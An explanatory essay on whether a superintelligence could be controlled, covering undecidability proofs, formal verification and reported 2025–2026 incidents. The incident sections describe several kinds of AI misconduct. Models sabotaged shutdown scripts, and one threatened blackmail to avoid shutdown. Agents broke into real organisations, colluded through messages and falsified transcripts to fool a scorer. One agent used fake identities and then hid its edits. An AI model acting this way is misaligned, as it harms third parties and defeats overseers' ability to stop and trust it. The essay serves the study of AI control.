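People already oversee experts whose work they do not understand. A judge without medical training can hear doctors on opposing sides, and a board can hire auditors, reward results and dismiss the chief executive. *What Success Might Look Like* extends this to superintelligence with a story about Alice, who owns a company run by an AI called SuperMind. She still meaningfully controls SuperMind, though she cannot follow the details of its work. The story illustrates a successful outcome but does not try to explain how people could reach one.

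In what economists call the principal–agent problem, one party has to get another, with different interests, to act on its behalf. Yampolskiy quotes the economist Joshua Gans, who treats control of a superintelligence as a version of this problem. Gans argues that a control problem arises only if the machine has different interests from the person who starts it, is more powerful than that person, and wants more resources than that person and everyone equally weak or weaker have. Boards and courts rarely oversee anyone more powerful than they are. A dishonest chief executive may know far more than the board, but she cannot overpower the police. Institutions could therefore direct a more intelligent machine as long as they, and other machines they could rely on, remained more powerful than it.

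## Has it been proved that a superintelligence cannot be controlled?

No. Several theorems show that no single procedure can correctly sort every possible program into safe and unsafe, which rules out a scanner that works on every AI system. Proving that control is impossible would also require showing that nobody can build even one superintelligent machine that stays under control, and none of the theorems shows that.

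### The halting problem

It is obvious that a program that counts down from ten and stops at zero will halt, and that one that counts upwards forever won't. Other short programs are much harder to judge. Suppose a program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Nobody knows whether it would ever stop, because nobody has proved or refuted Goldbach's conjecture, which says that no such number exists.

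In 1936 Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will halt. Suppose somebody had written such a program, H. She could use it to write another program, G, which takes the text of any program P and does the opposite of what H predicts:

- If H answers that P would halt when given its own text, G runs forever.
- If H answers that P would run forever, G halts.

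Now she gives G its own text as input. If H outputs that G will halt, G runs forever, and if H outputs that G will run forever, G halts. H is wrong either way, so no such program can exist. The halting problem is therefore undecidable, which means that no single procedure gets every case right, although many individual cases are easy.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to almost any question about what programs do, such as whether a program ever prints the number 7. For any program P, an engineer can write a wrapper that runs P with its output hidden and then prints 7. The wrapper prints 7 only if P halts, so a perfect test for printing 7 would solve the halting problem. The same method works for any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack. It does not apply to properties of a program's text, such as its length, which are easy to check.

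### The containment proof

The best-known attempt to apply these results to superintelligence is by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which a journal published in 2021. They assume the best case for the controllers, in which people can state exactly what counts as harm. The proof then runs as follows:

1. Suppose a program called Harm can always tell whether a program R, given data D, will harm people.
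2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and then carries out HarmHumans, a procedure that harms people and takes a finite time.
3. T harms nobody while it runs, because it has no contact with the outside world.
4. If T halts, HaltHarm goes on to harm people. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never reaches the harmful part. HaltHarm is therefore harmful exactly when T halts.
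5. By testing HaltHarm, Harm would reveal whether T halts on I.
6. This would work for every T and I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. No such program can exist.

If T is the search for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture, for example, Harm would have to settle the conjecture to give its verdict.

The proof is correct, but it concerns a test that works for all programs. To apply it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues add two assumptions. They assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any program, because the problems people want it to solve are so complex, and that its programming language must include at least one operation that harms people. They also require a containment strategy to block the machine whenever there is reason to predict harm and to let it act in all other cases, so a locked box that blocks everything would not count.

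The added assumptions are not enough, because a machine can simulate a program without doing what the program says. For example, a computer could run any program but output only the words "yes" and "no". It could carry out every possible computation, yet an engineer could prove that it will never print "maybe". If a machine carried out whatever instructions it received, including harmful ones, no test could correctly sort all its possible instructions into harmful and harmless, but nobody has to build a machine that way.

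Alfonseca and colleagues also used Rice's theorem to suggest that people might not know when a superintelligent machine had arrived. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues similarly that no procedure can reliably certify general intelligence. In practice, people recognised that Deep Blue was a strong chess player by watching it win.

### An order to disobey

Yampolskiy argues more broadly that a superintelligence cannot be controlled. He distinguishes four kinds of control and illustrates them with a self-driving car whose passenger says, "Please stop the car!"

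| Kind of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, such as the hard shoulder |
| Aligned | Works out that the passenger probably needs a toilet, and stops at the next services |
| Delegated | Does not wait for orders, and stops at a gym because the passenger could do with some exercise |

Yampolskiy argues against explicit control with a paradox in which someone orders the machine, "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has obeyed. He concludes that the machine is not under explicit control in either case.

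This shows that no machine can obey every order that people can put into words. The same is true of a soldier or a dog, and the limit has little to do with intelligence. A machine given an order it cannot obey could reply that the order makes no sense and wait for a better one, and people could still direct, correct or stop it. Yampolskiy himself doubts that literal obedience is desirable.

Under delegated control, people are by definition not in charge. Yudkowsky proposed that a machine should do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Yampolskiy objects that such a machine would serve an imagined future humanity, whose wishes people today might find appalling. This future humanity might even decide that nobody should have children.

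Most people would want implicit or aligned control, but he gives no separate proof against either. He describes them as compromises between the other two kinds that guarantee neither complete safety nor complete control. This is true of the car that drives on to the hard shoulder, since its passenger has to wait a little longer for it to stop. But she can still stop it, which is enough for control in the ordinary sense.

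Yampolskiy demands certainty because he thinks partial safety is worthless when humanity's survival is at stake. Small risks do add up. A method of control that fails with a probability of 1% each year has a 63% chance of failing within a century:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

That is a strong reason to want very reliable control, but it does not show that reliable control is unattainable. Yampolskiy also points out that nobody has proved the control problem solvable, but nobody has proved it unsolvable either. He quotes Yudkowsky's warning that "impossible" can mean either that there is a proof of impossibility or that the speaker can't see a way to do it. Despite his sweeping conclusion, he accepts that people could trade some of a machine's capability for some control, and that the result might be very useful and carry only limited risk.

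He also quotes the argument that even if engineers built a provably safe AI, someone could copy the program, remove the safety features and distribute the result. One controllable machine would therefore not protect the world from uncontrolled ones. But this is a problem of preventing misuse, and the argument assumes that the safe machine exists.

### Rulebooks, trust and self-modification

Three newer papers reach stronger or more precise results with similar methods.

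Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, study a system that judges whether programs always halt. It can answer "well-behaved", "not well-behaved" or "don't know". The system is accurate if it never gives a wrong verdict, and trusted if people assume it is accurate. It reasons at human level if it can solve every case that a person can provably solve. They prove that no system can have all three properties.

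In the simplest version, A always gives the same answer to the same question and never runs forever. The proof uses a program that runs A on the program's own text. If A answers "well-behaved", the program loops forever, and otherwise it halts. Both definite verdicts would be wrong:

- "Well-behaved" makes the program loop.
- "Not well-behaved" makes it halt.

An accurate A therefore has to output "don't know", and the program then halts. A person who trusts that A is accurate can follow this reasoning and conclude that the program is well-behaved, but A can never output that answer.

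The result also covers tests for harm. If A judges whether programs enter states that people have listed as harmful, and does not enter those states itself, it must again fail to solve a case that a person who trusts it can solve. A time limit does not help much. For any limit of T steps, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program with a short proof that it will not halt within T steps, but A has to run for almost T steps to give that answer.

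"Human-level" is an extremely demanding standard here, because a single failure on a program built to defeat A disqualifies A. A could still outperform every mathematician and programmer on all other tasks, much as Lucas's machine could fail on one peculiar sentence about numbers. A second machine that assumed A was accurate could also solve the case, so the gap is not between people and machines in general. For control, an accurate checker that sometimes answers "don't know" would be very useful. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that such a system could solve a vast number of interesting problems.

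In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) imagines an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that decides from the code whether to run them. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for programs it may allow and another for those it must refuse. Every verdict needs evidence that a machine can check in finite time. He considers three requirements: a program must never open a certain safe, its published report must not depend on a secret, and every customer must eventually get an answer.

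If a program breaks the first rule, the gatekeeper can prove it by running the program until the safe opens. But the gatekeeper cannot always prove that a program obeys the rule, even when it does. A program that must solve a puzzle before opening the safe obeys the rule only if the puzzle has no solution. For the other two rules, the gatekeeper has no general way to confirm either compliance or violation. If a customer is still waiting, for example, the answer may arrive in the next minute or never.

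However long the permissive rulebook is, if it never admits a bad program, it will leave out some acceptable program of about the same length as the rulebook. Adding that program does not solve the problem, because the longer rulebook will leave out another. But leaving out a safe program is usually a nuisance rather than a disaster. Pérez-Acle also shows that a gatekeeper can still work, but it needs a checkable list that includes everything it must admit and nothing it must refuse. It can turn away the programs in between. For instance, a bank might require its gatekeeper to accept 200 routine jobs and let it refuse anything unfamiliar.

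*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026), a preprint from June, is the most ambitious of the three papers. It argues that no algorithm for certifying the safety of general AI systems can avoid errors, recognize every safe system, and finish in a reasonable time all at once. It also argues that when a machine can rewrite itself, no algorithm can determine in every case whether a machine that is safe now will still be safe after its next change. A second AI could not solve this by supervising the first, the paper argues, because it would have to be just as general and would need a supervisor of its own.

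But Gumbau Mezquita accepts that people can, in principle, check one fixed machine at one moment. They could also reject any change to the machine that comes without a new proof, though this might rule out some safe improvements. He treats such restrictions as sacrifices of generality, speed or exactness, so he is claiming that safety requires sacrifices, not that safety is impossible. The chain of supervisors could also end with a simple proof checker, such as Lean's kernel, instead of another AI.

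### What the theorems leave possible

None of these results rules out a machine designed to be easy to check. A programmer who uses only loops with a fixed number of repetitions knows that every loop will end, however hard the halting problem is for other programs. Engineers have proved important properties of much larger programs, including the seL4 operating-system core. They can also leave the program unrestricted and check only the actions it requests. *The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) points out that Rice's theorem does not apply to this method.

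Alfonseca and colleagues reply that such restrictions would make a superintelligence useless. A machine that could help with epidemics, poverty or climate change would need a general programming language, powerful sensors and data about the whole world, and they think such a machine would be too complex to verify formally. They may be right about present methods, but this is a judgement about engineering that their theorem does not prove.

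A safety test can also be useful without being perfect. Suppose a gatekeeper rejects every program whose text contains a command to open the safe. If programs have no other way to open it, this test never admits a dangerous one, but it rejects some harmless ones, such as a program that opens the safe only if 1 equals 2. Undecidability means that any test that never admits a dangerous program must reject or fail to judge some safe ones. The test's practical value depends on whether the programs it admits are useful enough, which the theorems don't establish.

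Stopping a program does not require predicting what it will do. An operating system can end a program after ten seconds without calculating whether the program would ever have stopped by itself. The halting problem therefore does not prevent an off switch from working. It may be hard to know when to use the switch, and a capable machine may try to disable it, but neither difficulty follows from Turing's theorem.

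Real computers also have finite memory, whereas the theorems about halting assume that memory can grow without limit. A machine with n bits of memory and no outside input has at most 2ⁿ different states. If it is still running after 2ⁿ steps, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever. The halting problem is therefore decidable for such a machine. But checking every state is impractical even with only 100 bits of memory. There are about 10³⁰ states, and a computer that examined a billion billion of them per second would need about 40,000 years. Pérez-Acle similarly concludes that time limits make all three of his rules checkable, but that for some programs a checker that is always right has to work for nearly as long as the limit allows.

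A clever proof can avoid checking every state. To illustrate how difficult even very simple machines can be to analyse, Alfonseca and colleagues mentioned about 40 tiny programs that experts believed would run forever, though nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all the remaining cases of that size with a computer-checked proof. The general problem remains undecidable, but people can still solve particular cases with enough effort.

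The same theorems apply to ordinary software. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove that opening an app on a phone won't set off a chain of events that starts a nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day. If undecidability made a technology uncontrollable, phones would be uncontrollable too.

They reasonably doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. Most programmers want their code to work and have no reason to make it hard to check, but a hostile machine might deliberately write programs that defeat a test. Such obstacles were not typical in Pérez-Acle's simulations of 2.2 million random programs, but he could construct programs that produced them. Past experience with ordinary software is therefore poor evidence about a system that is looking for gaps in the tests. Operators could respond by refusing to run anything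 they cannot verify.

### Proof as a condition for running

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose to build a whole infrastructure on this rule. Their plan has three parts:

1. AI systems discover useful knowledge and methods, for example by training neural networks.
2. AI turns what they have discovered into ordinary code, together with a proof that the code meets a specification approved by people.
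3. Computers and other dangerous equipment check the proof and refuse to run code that lacks one.

The code in the second part is called proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. People would not have to trust the AI that wrote it, because even a superintelligence cannot produce a valid proof of a false theorem. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a proof checker with only 300 lines of code. They expect the systems people finally use will mostly not be neural networks, which are too messy to verify. A second AI could work out what a trained network had learned and rewrite that as code people can verify.

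They describe how this might stop terrorists who want to use AI to make a virus. The design program would not design a virus without a proof of safety, and the processors would not run an uncertified program. DNA synthesisers and drones would also need proofs. An attacker who removed the safety features from a copied AI would have no suitable computer to run it on. But this protection depends on a worldwide standard and hardware that detects tampering even by a superintelligent opponent.

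Tegmark and Omohundro call this the only path to controllable AGI. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem (not his incompleteness theorems), by which any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They argue that because a computer has a finite number of states, a safety property that has no proof can be violated, and that a powerful AI may find a way to do so.

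This is a good argument for wanting proofs, but it is weaker than its proponents suggest. A safe system may have a proof that is too long for anyone to find, so failing to find one does not show that the system is flawed. Even if there is a flaw, it may be too hard for any attacker to find. Nobody has proved that the encryption banks use is unbreakable, but banks rely on it because decades of attempts to break it have failed. A superintelligence would be a much more dangerous attacker, but the absence of a proof would not guarantee that it could succeed.

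AI has become better at the second part of the plan. Tegmark (2025) reported in *Provably Safe AI* that AI could write verified code in 82% of test cases in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. The share of programs that AI could verify had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. These results are for individual programs with specifications already written. Nobody has yet converted a large language model into verified code that can do the same work.

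### What counts as harm?

A proof shows only that a system meets its specification. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with requirements that are easy to state, such as that nobody can log in to a computer without a valid password, and leaving those such as "don't drive humanity extinct" for later. But a general guarantee against catastrophe would need a definition of the second kind of requirement.

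Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, argues that nobody will be able to prove soon that an AI is safe. Proofs apply to systems of symbols, and the physical world is not such a system. For example, engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. This ruled out certain faults in the software, but it didn't guarantee that the rover would land safely. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission will fail.

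Predicting harm to people is much harder. To prove that a new virus was harmless, a checker would need an accurate model of its effects on the human body. In 2022 researchers simulated one very simple cell, with two billion atoms, for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and the effects of a virus may take years to appear. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares the knowledge required to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Harm from information may be harder still to define, because a genuine photograph can mislead people out of context.

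A reader commenting on Dickson's post objects that defenders of formal verification often want something narrower. For example, a DNA synthesiser could come with a proof that it will never make any sequence on a list of known pathogens. Such a proof needs no model of the human body, but it would not protect anyone from a new pathogen not on the list. Someone has to decide which narrow guarantees matter most and notice when they are no longer enough.

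The difficulty of defining harm also affects the impossibility proof. Alfonseca and colleagues assume a procedure called HarmHumans, but their theorem would hold equally well if the procedure rang a bell instead of harming people. The theorem shows that even with a perfect definition of harm, no test for it would be perfect. Dickson's objection is a more serious problem for actual plans for safe AI, because it applies even to a cautious test of a single machine.

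Some requirements for control can be stated without defining harm. For example, the comment also mentions AI chips with a built-in time limit or a remote off switch. Engineers can specify that a chip must stop when it receives a certain signal, and might be able to prove that its circuits do so. The proof would not rule out copies of the AI running on other chips, or the AI persuading people not to send the signal. Tegmark and Omohundro expect advanced AI to be able to persuade, bribe or blackmail people, so they consider it risky to let small groups control anything that could cause a catastrophe.

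## What have recent failures to control AI systems shown?

Between April and July 2026, AI models undergoing tests broke into the computers of at least four real organisations. A year earlier, several models had interfered with attempts to shut them down. None of these systems was a superintelligence, and people regained control in every disclosed episode. The cases show that people can lose control of systems far less capable than a superintelligence, sometimes through ordinary carelessness, but they do not show that people would inevitably lose control of a superintelligence.

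### Maths problems and an off switch

Palisade Research, a group that tests AI models for risky behaviour, ran the best-known shutdown experiments in 2025. It gave each model a series of simple maths problems. After the third, a message warned that asking for the next one would shut the machine down, and the prompt told the model to allow this. According to TechRepublic's *These AI Models From OpenAI Defy Shutdown Commands, Sabotage Scripts*, three OpenAI models sabotaged the shutdown: codex-mini in 12 of 100 runs, o3 in 7 and o4-mini in 1. Models from Anthropic, Google and xAI always complied when told to allow the shutdown.

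A larger version of the test covered thirteen models. Thorstad reports that o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown and answered further problems in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over any other instruction. By contrast, Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that stricter wording raised Grok 4's rate from 93% to 97%. The two accounts probably describe different set-ups. If so, the result depends heavily on how the instruction reaches the model.

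Researchers at Google DeepMind then looked for the cause in the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote during Palisade's test. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports that the model treated finishing the problems as its main goal. When the researchers made clear that shutdown took priority, the resistance vanished. Thorstad adds that it also vanished when they told models that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. If the models had a survival drive, that message should have increased their resistance. Palisade's researchers had listed survival behaviour and ambiguous instructions among the possible explanations, but said these "can't be the whole explanation".

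The DeepMind result is evidence against a survival drive but fits the argument about instrumental goals, because the model stayed on to finish its task. It also shows that a clear instruction can override this incentive in current models. Developers may not be able to rely on this, because they would have to foresee every situation in which the instruction matters. Thorstad points out that nothing important was at stake in Palisade's test, and that most of the thirteen models showed little sign of resistance. He also describes an Anthropic test with higher stakes, in which Claude 4 read fictional emails about its coming shutdown and threatened to reveal a supervisor's affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

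### The Hugging Face break-in

The largest known failure happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems. In the test, ExploitGym, a model has to break into a target program through one particular weakness. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from the internet, and switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model trained to be highly persistent. Both worked as agents, running commands and pursuing a task over many steps without waiting for a person.

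Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI reported in August that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Agents given these tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some found that they could leave messages for one another. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in these messages.

OpenAI invited two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate the behavior of AI agents. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, agents ran code on parts of Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private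 code repositories between 11 and 13 July.

Most of the agents were looking for information about the program that would score their work. In a sample of 100 that joined during the busiest hour, 97 mentioned this aim. They had already worked out how to produce the correct answers, but expected the scorer to read their records and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI used no such check, so the agents could have received full marks without attacking anyone.

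In their written reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none that did so. Some agents also gave up their own chance of success, or ended their runs early, in experiments that might help the others. A drive to survive would not easily explain this, although many agents did seek shared credentials and computing resources, as one would expect from the argument about instrumental goals.

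About 7% of the transcripts contained actions that agents had falsified. All the falsifications that Wijk and colleagues found were small trials, and the agents' stated purpose was to fool the automated scorer, not people. But overseers also rely on these transcripts. There were far too many transcripts for people to read in six days, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them, although it was one of the two models they were investigating. The investigators noticed errors in its analysis and could not rule out that it had misled them.

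OpenAI's staff did not stop the attack. Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running at the same moment, and Wijk and colleagues think an unrelated process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI received an alert about its agents on 19 July and linked them to the breach the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warnings. An internal team saw agents using a message board in May. On 27 June, after a security alert, on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had taken over an internal service. It shut the service down and made repairs, but restarted the tests two days later.

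OpenAI could switch the models off once it understood what had happened, but shutting down every copy of a model requires knowing where each one is running. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the research model's family by 23 July, then found one more version and shut that down on 29 July.

### Three companies and an open-source project

After the news, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. The models' task was to find a secret on another computer. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but Anthropic and an outside contractor had misunderstood each other and left the machines online.

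The three models involved behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 obtained access to several hundred rows of a company's data. In all four of its runs it recognised that the company was real, and it never stopped for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran within about an hour. It had reasoned that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then talked itself into believing that it was in a simulation.
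- An unreleased research model compromised an organisation's application, then realised that the target was real and stopped by itself.

Anthropic considers these incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around the model). This is a reasonable description of a model that attacks a real company because it has been told the company is fictional. It fits Opus 4.7 less well, since that model continued after recognising that the company was real. The research model's decision to stop is encouraging, but Anthropic warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

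Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a related problem at the end of July, in an exercise where staff had deliberately allowed internet access. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of the cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

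In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A security alert led AISI's staff to the agent on 28 July, and they stopped all the runs within an hour. They found no resulting harm, but said that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

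Some of AISI's tasks had faulty instructions that made them seem impossible to complete within the permitted scope. But agents also went beyond that scope in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI could not determine when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

Anthropic found trouble in about one run in 23,500 and AISI in one run in 12, but neither figure indicates how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use. Anthropic counted every run in which a model might have reached the internet, whereas AISI gave its models open access and a hard task. AISI's ten runs were also not independent, because later agents found and used instructions that an earlier one had left online.

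### Pauses and a withheld model

The developers stopped the agents involved and also paused other work. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic halted its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, and later said it had also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused training again in September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the decision came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions while searching federal websites. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links the pause to a separate incident on 20 September, when a research model escaped a restricted training environment, and its headline says that a kill switch failed.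 Later that month Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

These decisions are evidence that people still have control in the most basic sense, since they could stop the systems and did. They also count against the claim that competition will always prevent a company from pausing. But the pauses were short and came after the incidents. Withholding a model protects the public only from what it might do after release, and all of the break-ins happened during testing.

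OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with its models cut off from the internet. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI addestra l’AI senza Internet dopo le evasioni degli agenti* reports that Anthropic had made the same change, and that OpenAI does not claim to have eliminated the risk. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes a central stop system, called Control Room, that OpenAI also introduced. The software that runs a model must receive permission from Control Room before the model can produce output, and it receives none if somebody stops the task or Control Room breaks down. A stop can take up to 35 seconds, which is quick for present systems but would give a machine running at 10,000 times human pace the equivalent of about four days.

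On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, he called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No court has tested these allegations yet. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI denies systematically neglecting safety and says that every large developer faces such risks. The company has agreed to let four outside groups, including METR, examine its models and safeguards. But one of them, Apollo Research, can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold some material.

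### Warning or ordinary security failure?

Some security specialists see little new here. McKerchar (2026), writing for the security company Sophos, described the Hugging Face breach as more about containment than about the attacker and argued that long-established security basics still decide the outcome. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasizes missed warnings. Plenty of evidence supports this reading. Staff left machines online by mistake, let tests continue after alerts and set tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software used in its public products could reduce its models' tendency to attack outside systems more than a hundredfold.

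Others see a warning in the agents' behaviour. Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) calls it "genie behavior", which suggests a wish granted in a way nobody wanted. AISI said it had never before seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. OpenAI described the Hugging Face attack as the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation. OpenAI also found that training had reinforced some earlier cheating by rewarding it.

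The two readings are compatible. Weak security explains how the agents reached other people's computers, but not why so many of them continued after writing that they were out of bounds. Better security would have prevented much of the damage, and it is useful whatever a model's aims are. But a more capable system could find weaknesses that its operators missed, as OpenAI's agents already did. The same security would then provide less protection.

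People's success in stopping these systems is also weak evidence that they could stop a superintelligence. Investigators could reconstruct the Hugging Face attack partly because the agents wrote down their plans to cheat in plain language, apparently without trying to hide them from human readers. A system that set out to deceive its overseers might leave no such record.
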